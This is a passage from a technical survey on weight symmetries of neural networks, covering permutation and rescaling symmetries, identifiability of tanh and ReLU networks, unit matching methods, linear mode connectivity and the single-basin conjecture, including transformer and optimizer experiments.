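|---|---|---|
| Permutation | A single 1 in each row and column, zeros elsewhere | tanh, sigmoid, GELU |
| Semi-permutation | No negative entries, columns that sum to 1, at most one positive entry per row | ReLU, sets of attention heads |
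| Orthogonal | Rotations and reflections | RMSNorm |
| Invertible | Any matrix with an inverse | Linear layers, the inside of an attention head |

A semi-permutation can split a unit into two that carry, for example, 30% and 70% of its activation, and the next layer adds the shares back together. This leaves the function unchanged because ReLU(z) = ReLU(αz) + ReLU((1 − α)z) for any α between 0 and 1. Attention heads can be split in the same way. Splitting makes a network wider, so semi-permutations are useful for comparing networks of different widths. Between layers of equal width, a semi-permutation is just a permutation, because there are no spare rows for a second share.

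The classes are not quite nested, although Theus and colleagues describe each as a strict subset of the next. A semi-permutation matrix can have a column with entries 0.3 and 0.7, which has length 0.76, while every column of an orthogonal matrix has length 1. The table also has no row for rescalings, which are invertible but in general neither semi-permutations nor orthogonal. It lists tanh under permutations, although tanh networks also allow sign flips, which are orthogonal. The table is best read as a rough ordering of the classes by how much freedom they allow.

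### Are these all the symmetries?

Call a network irreducible if no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. According to *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), Héctor Sussmann showed in 1992 that two irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function if and only if these symmetries (exchanging and negating hidden units) turn one into the other. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) adds explicitly that the two networks must have the same number of hidden units.

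The reason is that a tanh unit cannot be replaced by a combination of different tanh units. If two networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of tanh units that is constant. No such sum is constant when every unit varies with the input, no two units are equal up to sign, and no outgoing weight is zero. So each unit in one network must cancel against a unit in the other that is equal to it up to sign. An irreducible network with ten hidden units therefore has exactly 10! × 2¹⁰ = 3,715,891,200 realizers of its own size, which differ only trivially. Charles Fefferman later gave conditions under which the function of a deeper tanh network determines its architecture and weights, up to the same symmetries.

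Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, reversing the direction of a ReLU unit changes the network's output only by a linear function, and the linear functions from several units may cancel. This is why the ramp can be written both as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(−x), although no permutation or rescaling relates the two versions. Reversing both units leaves x − (x − 1) = 1, which the output bias absorbs, and neither version has a redundant unit. Zhao and colleagues summarize a theorem by Petzka and others as excluding further symmetries in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, unless two units have their kinks in the same place. The ramp is a counterexample to that summary if the output has a bias, but its extra symmetry requires outgoing weights that balance exactly, so almost any small change to the weights would remove it.

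For deeper ReLU networks, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed in 2020 how to recover the weights from the function. With two inputs, the function looks like folded paper. Each first-layer unit makes a straight crease where it switches on. A second-layer unit makes a crease that bends wherever it crosses a first-layer crease, and the angle of the bend depends on the weight between the two units. If all the creases are known, one can work out which unit made each of them and how the units are connected, up to permutation and rescaling.

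Grigsby and colleagues spell out the conditions the method requires. The creases must be in general position, so that they do not meet in special ways. The output must have a fold wherever a unit switches on or off, at least in the places the method uses. Each crease must also cross the crease of every unit in the neighbouring layers, because the method reads the weight between two units from the bend where their creases cross.

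Other theorems concern which architectures have any weights without hidden symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues use this term for changes of the weights that keep the function the same but are not combinations of permutations and rescalings. Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that if no layer is wider than the one before it, some region of the space of weights is free of hidden symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues proved the same for networks in which no layer is narrower than the input. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends the result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units.

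The "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, and for each of these the theorem guarantees only a region of weights without hidden symmetries, which may be small. Grigsby and colleagues note that the weights with hidden symmetries also fill a region of positive size in every ReLU architecture with a hidden layer. To see which case is more common, they drew weights at random and estimated the number of independent ways that small changes to the weights could alter the function. They expect this number to equal the number of weights minus the number of hidden units when there are no hidden symmetries. The chance of having no hidden symmetries fell towards 0 as networks got deeper and rose towards 1 as the input and the layers got wider together. But these networks were untrained, so the experiment does not show how common hidden symmetries are after training.

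### Dead units, duplicates and unused connections

The simplest exception is a dead unit, which outputs zero for every input. For example, a ReLU unit with incoming weight 0 is dead whether its bias is 0 or −1. Rescaling cannot turn a bias of −1 into 0, so no standard symmetry relates the two units. In later layers, a unit can be dead even if its incoming weights are not 0. Its inputs are the activations of other ReLU units, which are never negative, so it is dead if its incoming weights and bias are all negative. Small changes to such a unit's incoming weights, and any change to its outgoing weights, leave the function unchanged.

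Duplicate units are another exception. If two units have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give the same function as 2 and −1. Sussmann's theorem covers only irreducible networks, which excludes dead and duplicate units because one could remove a dead unit or merge two duplicates without changing the function.

A ReLU network can have symmetries beyond the standard ones even after all spare units are removed. Grillo and Montúfar constructed a whole region of weights in which no unit can be removed, yet the weights can change continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers, taken alone, has only the standard symmetries, while the whole network has others. Checking each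 pair of layers separately therefore cannot rule out hidden symmetries.

Grigsby and colleagues list several ways in which hidden symmetries arise. A later layer may flatten out detail that earlier layers produced, so that the weights behind the detail no longer matter. Or two units in neighbouring layers may never be active together, in which case the weight between them has no effect. For example, let the first layer compute u₁ = ReLU(x) and u₂ = ReLU(−x), and let a unit in the next layer compute

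v = ReLU(u₂ + w·u₁ − 1).

If w is zero or negative, v is active only when x is below −1, where u₁ is zero. So w = 0 and w = −5 give the same v for every x. One cannot simply remove u₁ if other units in the next layer use it.

This difference is less clearly trivial than one involving a dead unit. At x = −3, v is 2 in both networks. If a researcher forces u₁ to 1 at that point, v stays at 2 when w = 0 but drops to 0 when w = −5. So, unlike in permuted networks, the same intervention on matching units does not always have the same effect. But no input makes u₁ equal to 1 while x is −3. The difference is therefore trivial if "mechanism" means what happens when the network runs on real inputs, but substantive if it includes responses to every possible intervention. An experiment that forces activations could detect it.

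These exceptions make it hard to define a trivial difference as one that a symmetry removes. If only the standard symmetries count, the definition is too narrow, because two networks that differ only in the weights of a dead unit would differ substantively. Counting every change that preserves the function as a symmetry would make all differences between networks with the same function trivial, even when one network sorts a list and the other counts its entries. Finding a permutation or rescaling that turns one network into another is good evidence that they differ trivially, but failing to find one doesn't show that they differ substantively, because the remaining difference may be only a dead unit.

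### Symmetries that hold only on the data

So far "the same function" has meant the same output for every possible input, but a network receives only some of those inputs. If a corner pixel is black in every picture, the weights on that pixel can take any value without changing the output on those pictures. Zhao and colleagues use the term "data-dependent symmetry" for a change that preserves the output on a particular set of inputs. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) addresses the opposite question of when a ReLU network's outputs on a finite set of inputs are enough to determine its weights, up to permutation and rescaling.

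Effective symmetries became important when researchers tried to remove permutation symmetry altogether. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024), Lim, Putterman and colleagues built networks whose hidden units are not interchangeable. One design fixes some of each unit's incoming weights during training, in a different pattern for each unit. They proved that when the fixed weights are zero, these patterns alone rule out reordering the units. Another design replaces the usual non-linearity with one that mixes the units through a fixed random matrix, which removes rescaling symmetry as well as permutation symmetry. Lim and colleagues believe that the fixed-weight design also removes rescaling symmetry, but have not proved it.

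If permutation symmetry makes averaging two trained networks fail, these networks should average well without matching. Those with fixed weights averaged well, in some cases perfectly, and better than ordinary networks did after matching. But the fixed weights had to be large, typically about 1 in size, compared with around 0.03 for the trained weights. This is puzzling, because in theory fixing them at zero is enough to break the symmetry.

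Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, explain why. Their example has two hidden units and four inputs, and the inputs always have the form

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = (s, εs, t, εt),

where s and t vary and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. There are four inputs but only two independent quantities. Unit 1 can read only x₁ and x₄, and unit 2 can read only x₂ and x₃. The other weights are fixed at zero, so no one can exchange the units by reordering the weights.

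Suppose that unit 1 computes ReLU(s) and unit 2 computes ReLU(t), each with a single weight of 1. To exchange roles, they would need different weights. Unit 1 receives t only through x₄ = εt, so it needs a weight of 1/ε to compute ReLU(t). Unit 2 needs the same weight on x₂ to compute ReLU(s). Bürgin and colleagues define the realization cost as the smallest size of the weights that let a unit compute a given function, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

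| ε | Weight each unit needs for the other's role | Summed squares, original roles | Summed squares, exchanged roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 200 |
| 0 | Impossible | 2 | Impossible |

Training tends to favour small weights, especially if it includes a penalty on large ones. When ε is 0.1, separate runs should therefore give each unit the same role nearly every time. When ε is 1, units can exchange roles with no disadvantage, so chance decides which unit does what, just as in an ordinary network. The symmetry still holds on the data, even though it is formally broken. Bürgin and colleagues expect real inputs to be closer to this case, because each pixel usually shares much of its information with others, so a unit with no connection to one pixel can get the information it needs from the rest.

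Large fixed weights prevent units from taking over one another's roles. To do so, a unit would have to cancel its own fixed weights and reproduce the other unit's. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the two sets of fixed weights, measured only along directions in which the inputs vary. If there are m units and the inputs vary in only a small number of directions, k, some pair of units is bound to be close together. Bürgin and colleagues' lower bound on the smallest distance accounts for this crowding with a factor of m^(−2/k). For 64 units, this factor is about 0.016 when k = 2, 0.35 when k = 8 and 0.77 when k = 32.

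Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained networks of this width with large fixed weights on artificial data and averaged pairs without matching. Training accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points when k = 2, by 15.7 when k = 8 and by 6.1 when k = 32, although they averaged only two pairs for each value of k. On handwritten digits, fully connected networks whose fixed weights were all zero performed badly when averaged, much like ordinary networks, and matching restored most of the lost performance. The theory assumes that the inputs lie exactly in a flat subspace, which real data do only approximately.

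Is an effective symmetry trivial? Take the example with ε = 1, so that inputs have the form (s, s, t, t), and compare two networks with their roles exchanged:

A(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₃)

B(x) = ReLU(x₄) + 2·ReLU(x₂)

Both networks give 7 at (3, 3, 1, 1), but at (3, 0, 0, 0), which never occurs in the data, A gives 6 and B gives 0. If the function includes such inputs, A and B compute different functions. If it covers only inputs that occur in the data, each hidden unit in A has a counterpart in B with the same activation and the same effect on the output. The difference is then trivial when the computation is described in terms of s and t, because A and B compute the function in the same way, but a description in terms of the four inputs shows that they take their information from different ones.

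Agreement on the data does not by itself make a difference trivial. The two networks for |x| also agree on every input from −10 upwards, but g has a unit that computes ReLU(−x), and h has no unit whose activation matches it, even after rescaling. The difference between A and B is trivial because their units correspond, which they do only while x₁ equals x₂ and x₃ equals x₄. If the sensor that supplies x₂ fails, B loses its largest term, while A is unaffected.

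## Matching two networks and joining them by a straight line

To find out which weight symmetry, if any, relates two particular networks, researchers search for a permutation of the first network's units that brings its weights or activations close to the second's. There are far too many permutations to try them all. Researchers check the one they find by moving in a straight line from the permuted weights to the second network's weights and measuring the loss along the way.

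### The loss barrier

Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two trained networks and L(θ) the loss at weights θ. The point a fraction t of the way along the line is (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B. The loss barrier is the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of

L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − [(1 − t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B)].

The term in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one endpoint to the other. Ainsworth and colleagues instead subtract the average of the two endpoint losses, which gives the same result when those losses are equal. The loss is usually highest near the midpoint, so many papers report only the value there.

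At x = 2, where the correct output is 1, the networks on the line between the two-unit ramp and its copy with swapped units output (1 − 2t)². The squared error is [1 − (1 − 2t)²]², which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, so on this input there is a barrier of 1 between a network and a reordered copy of itself. Undoing the swap makes the two lists of weights identical, so the barrier disappears.

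Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if there is no significant barrier between them, but what counts as significant varies. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, say that the usual threshold is the noise in the estimate of the loss, but in their experiments they call networks "essentially linearly connected" if a permutation lowers the barrier a lot.

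### The single-basin conjecture

In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that permutation symmetry accounts for nearly all the barriers between networks trained by SGD. Informally, one can reorder the units of most SGD solutions so that no barrier remains between any two of them. The reordered solutions would then lie in one basin, a region of weight space where the loss stays low, and the rest of the landscape would contain copies of that basin with the units in other orders. Two matched networks could still have different weights, but every network on the straight line between them would do the task about as well.

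According to Sharma and colleagues, Entezari and colleagues proved that a suitable permutation very probably exists for two sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. For trained networks, Entezari and colleagues compared the barriers between separately trained networks with the barriers between a single trained network and randomly shuffled copies of it. A statistical test detected no difference between the two sets. They also searched for actual permutations by simulated annealing, which tries random changes and accepts bad ones less and less often. The search took days and reduced the barriers only modestly.

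The comparison showed that barriers between separately trained networks are as high as those between shuffled copies. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the result would be the same if there were many unrelated basins, with no permutation that could remove the barriers between separately trained networks. The only trained networks that Entezari and colleagues joined without a barrier had a single hidden layer and classified MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Better evidence required a way to find permutations that remove the barriers.

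### Three ways to find a permutation

In 2022 Ainsworth and colleagues published three methods for matching the units of two networks. One of them, activation matching, pairs units that respond alike, and others had used versions of it before. The method runs the same training examples through both networks and records the activations of a given layer in two tables, Z_A and Z_B, with a row for each unit and a column for each example. It then finds the permutation matrix P that minimizes the sum of squared differences between Z_A and PZ_B.

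Reordering the rows of Z_B does not change their overall size, so it is enough to maximize the sum of the products of paired activations. The entry in row i and column j of the table C = Z_A Z_Bᵀ is the product of the activations of A's unit i and B's unit j, summed over all examples. Choosing P means picking one entry from each row and each column of C so that their total is as large as possible.

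This is the linear assignment problem, which also describes giving each of several workers a different job. Taking the largest entry first can fail. If the rows of C are (9, 8) and (8, 1), taking the 9 leaves only the 1, for a total of 10, while the two 8s give 16. Standard algorithms find the best assignment quickly. Each layer is a separate assignment problem.

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the permutations that bring B's weights closest to A's, which is the same as maximizing the sum of the products of corresponding weights. Write A₁, …, A_L and B₁, …, B_L for the two networks' weight matrices, P₁, …, P_(L−1) for the permutations of B's hidden layers, and ⟨·,·⟩ for the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The quantity to maximize is

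⟨A₁, P₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₂, P₂B₂P₁ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨A_L, B_L P_(L−1)ᵀ⟩.

The middle terms each contain two permutations, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. With more than one hidden layer, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Ainsworth and colleagues also proved that guaranteeing an answer within a fixed factor of the best one is equally out of reach. They settled for an approximate procedure:

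1. Start with B's units in their existing order.
2. Take one hidden layer, ℓ, and hold the order of all the others fixed. The best order for this layer is now an ordinary assignment problem with the table A_ℓ P_(ℓ−1) B_ℓᵀ + A_(ℓ+1)ᵀ P_(ℓ+1) B_(ℓ+1). The first part compares the units' incoming weights and the second their outgoing weights.
3. Do the same for the other hidden layers, in random order.
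4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The procedure always stops, but it may not find the best answer. It took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 units and 33 seconds for ResNet50. In a handful of tests, Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network themselves, and the procedure recovered the exact shuffle in three or four passes over the layers. When they merged two ImageNet classifiers, the merged network's accuracy was about 7% if they stopped after one pass and 51% if they continued until nothing changed.

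The third method, the straight-through estimator, tries to minimize the loss at the midpoint directly. Gradient descent alone cannot do this, because a permutation cannot change by a small amount. The method keeps an extra set of free weights, which can take any values and start equal to A's. At each step, it finds the permutation of B closest to the free weights, averages the permuted B with A, and computes the gradient of the average's loss with respect to the permuted weights. It then uses that gradient to update the free weights, as if they had been averaged with A in place of the permuted B. The first step reproduces weight matching, and later steps improve on it using the training data. This method performed best of the three but needed by far the most computation.

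### Early results and the need for width

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks with three layers of 512 units. After weight matching or the straight-through estimator, the midpoint had a lower test loss than either endpoint.

For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, a barrier remained after matching at the standard width on CIFAR-10. It shrank as Ainsworth and colleagues widened the layers and eventually reached zero, which they believed was the first such result for separately trained ResNets. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, put the required width at 16 to 32 times the standard. Barriers between VGG-16 networks also fell as width increased, but Ainsworth and colleagues could not train VGG-16 at eight times the standard width because it needed more memory than their hardware had.

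On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching reduced the barrier between two ResNet50 networks of standard width by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that matching requires networks wide enough for the complexity of their data, and that it would work better on ImageNet with wider networks. But they also report that matching failed for VGG networks on MNIST, a very simple dataset, so insufficient width cannot be the whole explanation. Matching also failed early in training, on small fully connected networks trained with unsuitable learning rates, and on ConvNeXt, an architecture with comparatively few permutation symmetries.

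Ainsworth and colleagues concede that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width, so these failures do not refute it. The experiments can only support it in particular cases.

### Two perfect networks that no permutation can join

Ainsworth and colleagues also built two networks by hand for which one can check every permutation. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the task is to label a point positive if x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. Both networks have two hidden layers of two units, output −v₁ − v₂, and label a point positive if the output is at least 0.

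| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | u₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁), u₂ = ReLU(−x₂) | v₁ = ReLU(1 − u₁), v₂ = ReLU(u₂) |
| Network B | u₁ = ReLU(x₁), u₂ = ReLU(1 + x₂) | v₁ = ReLU(u₁), v₂ = ReLU(1 − u₂) |

Both networks compute −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂) everywhere in the square. This function is 0 in the top left quarter and negative in the other three. Network A tests x₂ in its first layer and passes x₁ along for the second layer to test. Network B tests them in the opposite order.

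There are four ways to order B's hidden units. If the first layer keeps its order, its weights of 1 and A's weights of −1 average to 0, so the midpoint network's output doesn't depend on its input, and it labels every point negative. If the first layer's units swap places, the midpoint network computes −ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and labels the whole half of the square with x₂ ≥ x₁ positive. The order of the second layer's units changes neither result. All four midpoints therefore mislabel a quarter of the square, although A and B make no errors.

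The architecture allows perfect solutions that no permutation can join. This is consistent with the conjecture, which covers only solutions found by SGD. If permutations do join those solutions, part of the reason must be which solutions training tends to find. Ainsworth and colleagues describe this as a bias of SGD and related methods, but do not know how it arises. They think the same construction would fit inside larger networks, for instance by making some layers of a ResNet pass their input through unchanged.

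### Averaged units vary too little

Some barriers arise because averaging two networks' weights makes the units vary less. Suppose two matched units in the first hidden layer compute totals (before the non-linearity) that have the same variance and a correlation of ρ. The averaged unit computes the mean of the two totals, which has (1 + ρ)/2 times the original variance. With a correlation of 0.4, it loses 30% of the variance. The next layer averages again, starting from inputs that already vary too little, so a deep network can lose most of its signal.

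Keller Jordan and colleagues identified this variance collapse in 2022 and proposed renormalizing the merged network's activations. The problem is especially bad with batch normalization because it standardizes each unit's activations using stored averages, which no longer fit after merging. Recomputing the averages from data fixes this, and Ainsworth and colleagues did so in their ImageNet experiment at the suggestion of Jordan's group.

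The first ResNets joined without a barrier used layer normalization, which standardizes activations separately for each example. According to Kiss and colleagues, the repair extended the results to networks with batch normalization or no normalization. But the repair slightly weakens the claim, because a repaired midpoint is not exactly the average of the two networks.

### Matched networks are still far apart

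Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that matching does not work by making the two sets of weights nearly equal. They measured the distance between pairs of networks before and after weight matching, and the barrier at the midpoint afterwards. They also estimated the barrier by extrapolating the loss to the midpoint from its slope and curvature at each endpoint.

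| Network and data | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Estimated barrier | Actual barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 7.52 | 0.17 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | 0.93 | −0.18 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | 0.04 | −0.03 |

A negative barrier means the midpoint has a lower loss than the endpoints do on average. Except on MNIST, the actual barrier is much lower than the estimate, so the networks are too far apart for closeness to explain why averaging them works. If two weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, reducing the distance between them by 7% raises their cosine from 0 to only about 0.14.

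Ito and colleagues explain the low barriers by breaking each weight matrix into its singular directions. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces. Each piece takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. A permutation changes the directions but not the singular values. In ten networks trained from different seeds, the singular values of the hidden layers were nearly the same, so the networks differed mainly in their directions. Weight matching prioritizes the directions with large singular values and aligns them best. The activations that reach a hidden layer also point mostly along these directions.

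For example, suppose the inputs to a layer always have the form (s, 0). One network multiplies the first number by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, and the other multiplies the first by 3 and the second by −1. Their weights are a distance of 2 apart, but both layers turn (s, 0) into (3s, 0), and so does their average. Much of the difference that remains between networks after matching may likewise lie in directions that the activations rarely occupy.

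The straight-through estimator works differently, and Ito and colleagues used a later method with the same aim. That method left the distance between the VGG11 networks at 799.8 and hardly aligned their singular directions, yet the barrier was only 0.06. Two quite different pairings of units can therefore both remove most of a barrier, so a low barrier does not establish that a particular unit in one network corresponds to a particular unit in the other.

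### Do three networks fit in one basin?

Nearly all of these experiments matched two networks at a time. The picture of a single basin requires more than that. If A and B can each be joined to C, the line between A and B may still cross a barrier, just as the straight line between the two ends of an L-shaped valley crosses the hillside. Sharma and colleagues therefore distinguish three claims:

- **Weak connectivity.** For any two networks in a set, some permutation of one removes the barrier between them. Each pair may need a different permutation.
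- **Simultaneous weak connectivity.** For two sequences of networks, such as the successive stages of two training runs, one permutation removes the barrier between every pair of corresponding members.
- **Strong connectivity.** Each network in a set has a single permutation, and once all the networks are in these orders, no barrier remains between any two of them.

For ten networks, weak connectivity allows 45 different permutations, one for each pair, while strong connectivity allows only ten, one for each network. Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity, but not the reverse. Sharma and colleagues argue that the formal version of Entezari's conjecture implies the strong form if a permuted SGD solution is assumed to be an SGD solution too. The theorem about untrained networks and the matching experiments established only the weak form.

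In one early experiment, Ainsworth and colleagues went beyond pairs and merged five MNIST networks at once. The average had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the original networks, but its test accuracy was 98.3%, slightly below their 98.5% to 98.7%. The low loss of the five-network average also does not show whether the lines between individual pairs are free of barriers.

Sharma and colleagues found good evidence for the simultaneous form. They trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, found a permutation at the end of training and applied it to earlier stages of the same runs. Without matching, the error rate rose by around 70 percentage points along the line between the trained networks. With the same permutation applied at every stage, it rose by only 3 to 8 points between corresponding stages, even early in training. Weight matching had failed when applied directly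 to the early stages, so suitable permutations existed that it could not find.

The same permutation also worked after pruning, which repeatedly removes small weights and retrains the network. Sharma and colleagues used the permutation to transfer the pattern of surviving weights from one network to the other. The other network could then be retrained to its original accuracy with only about 7% of its weights. Without the permutation, the transferred pattern failed at every level of pruning.

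To test the strong form, they trained networks A, B and C, matched A and B each to C, and measured the barrier between the permuted A and B. For both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, this barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it remained much higher than when they matched A and B directly. They conjecture that strong connectivity holds for very wide networks, and note that their matching methods may have missed better permutations. Ito and colleagues ran a similar test and found a lower barrier with weight matching than with the straight-through approach. Their explanation is that weight matching lines up the leading directions of both networks with those of the third, so the two tend to line up with each other, while the straight-through approach chooses a permutation only for a good midpoint and doesn't have this effect.

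### Transformers need rotations as well

The early successes involved fully connected and convolutional networks. Transformers have more symmetries, and matching two transformers by permutation alone leaves a substantial barrier between them. Theus and colleagues therefore matched each part of a transformer using the class of symmetry that applies to it. They permuted the feed-forward units and the attention heads, and rotated the residual stream. Inside each head, they compared the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O, which the head's symmetries leave unchanged.

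Their most successful method starts from weight matching, then adjusts the permutations and the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the training loss of networks near the midpoint. They tested it on small vision transformers, which classify pictures, and on small GPT-2-style language models trained on a collection of books. Both kinds had six layers and eight heads per layer, with 256 numbers per token in the vision models and 512 in the language models. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

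| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with a rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with a rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The rotation matters, since learned matching eliminated the barrier between vision transformers only when it could rotate the residual stream. The gradient steps mostly made small corrections to the rotation and barely changed the permutations that weight matching had found. A rotation of 256 numbers can vary in 32,640 independent ways, which gives the method a lot of freedom to fit the midpoint, but every choice leaves the endpoint's function unchanged. A zero barrier is therefore evidence that some symmetry joins the two networks.

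Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* that the method first rewrites each attention head in terms of the two products, so the straight line joins these products rather than the original matrices. The average of two such products can require queries with up to twice as many entries, so the networks along the line may not fit the original architecture, even though both endpoints do.

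### Optimizers, bent paths and small peaks

Zhang and colleagues repeated the language-model experiment on five collections of text, with models of about 30 million weights. They trained the models with two optimizers (rules that turn gradients into weight changes), AdamW, which is the standard choice for large networks, and Muon, a newer method that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. After matching, the straight line between two networks trained with the same optimizer still had a barrier of 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon. When they allowed the path one bend and trained the point where it bends, the barriers fell to between 0.01 and 0.06.

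The bent paths do not support the conjecture for language models, because the conjecture requires loss to stay low along the straight line too. A bent path shows only that two solutions lie in a connected region of low loss. Other researchers had already found bent and curved low-loss paths between image classifiers in 2018, without any matching.

Zhang and colleagues also built a case in which the choice of optimizer determines whether two solutions can be joined at all. The inputs come in opposite pairs, x and −x, the target outputs are never zero, and the network has two hidden ReLU units without biases. Each unit can be active on at most one input in a pair, so one unit must handle x and the other −x. If the units swap roles gradually, the weighted sum that one of them computes on x must pass through zero. At that point the unit outputs zero on both inputs, and the network gets at least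 one target output wrong.

The perfect solutions therefore fall into separate groups, according to which unit handles which inputs. AdamW's weight penalty limits the largest single weight, while Muon's limits the largest singular value. For suitably chosen data, these limits select different groups. Any path between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution, straight or curved, must then reach a squared-error loss of at least 1/2. The proof applies to solutions that satisfy each optimizer's limit in a network with only two hidden units. In the experiments with GPT-2 models, the loss along a bent path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution stayed between 3.48 and 3.55, close to the endpoint losses of 3.51 and 3.48.

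In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) joined a pair of diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, and a pair of small models that match pictures to captions. In each pair, they moved one network's weights towards the other's a few layers at a time, retraining after each move to bring the loss back down. This gave winding low-loss paths, although some layers did not quite reach the other network's weights. Yao and colleagues did not match units or test straight lines, so their results leave the single-basin conjecture untested for these models.

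Kiss and colleagues found that test accuracy along the line between two matched image classifiers rises slightly near either endpoint and then falls towards the midpoint. In 50 pairs of ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way towards the matched partner raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving towards an unmatched partner lowered it by 0.07 points, and moving the same distance in a random direction had almost no effect.

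In another control, they reflected about half of the partner's weights, chosen at random, across the first network's corresponding weights, which left the distance between each pair unchanged. The gain disappeared, so the weights that still differ after matching carry some information useful for the task.

### Where the conjecture has support

The evidence for the weak form is strongest for fully connected networks on simple images and for very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. For vision transformers, the evidence covers only models with roughly 3 million weights on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and it supports only a version of the conjecture that allows rotations as well as permutations.

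At ordinary widths, the conjecture has much less support. Kiss and colleagues found that matching left large barriers between ResNet-20 networks at one and two times the standard width, and about a third of the barrier between the ResNet50 networks on ImageNet. The language models that still had a significant barrier after matching were far smaller than those in commercial use, and these experiments give no reason to expect lower or higher barriers in larger models. The main evidence for the strong form of the conjecture, which a single basin requires, is that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider.

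## Does a low-loss line show a shared mechanism?

Experiments that match two trained networks measure only the loss at points along the line between them. When matching removes the barrier, many readers conclude that training found the same solution twice. That conclusion assumes that two networks joined by a low-loss line share a mechanism. The converse assumption is that a low-loss line joins any two networks that share a mechanism, once their units are in the right order. If the converse holds, a barrier that no symmetry removes is a sign of different mechanisms. Either assumption could be true without the other.

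### Planted cues

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied image classifiers that rely on different parts of a picture. They treat a picture as the product of separate factors that vary independently, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention resets one factor and leaves the others alone. A network is invariant to an intervention if its average loss stays the same when that factor takes random values. Write I(θ) for the set of interventions to which the network with weights θ is invariant. Two networks are mechanistically similar if

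I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

This definition involves only inputs and outputs. Two networks that compute the same function respond the same way to every change in the input, so they always count as mechanistically similar, even if one sorts a list and the other counts its entries. A difference in invariances is more informative than a match. If changing the background worsens one network's performance and not the other's, the two cannot be recognizing objects in the same way.

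Lubana and colleagues planted cues in standard datasets to get networks with known differences. In CIFAR-10 they added a box of 3 by 3 pixels whose position depended on the class. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the box's colour gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. For a third dataset, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of clothing from the class with the same number. Such cues are easier to learn than the objects, so networks trained on pictures with cues come to rely on them. They then tested each network on pictures with the cue, without it, with a random cue, and with the cue kept but the underlying picture replaced.

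Accuracy fell along the straight line between a ResNet-18 trained with cues and one trained without them, and activation matching did not help. The researchers easily found a low-loss curved path of the form (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂ by training the middle point θ₁₂ to keep the loss low. Earlier theory implies that a continuous low-loss path exists between any two solutions if the network has enough spare units, whatever mechanisms they use. A low-loss curved path is therefore not evidence that two networks share a mechanism.

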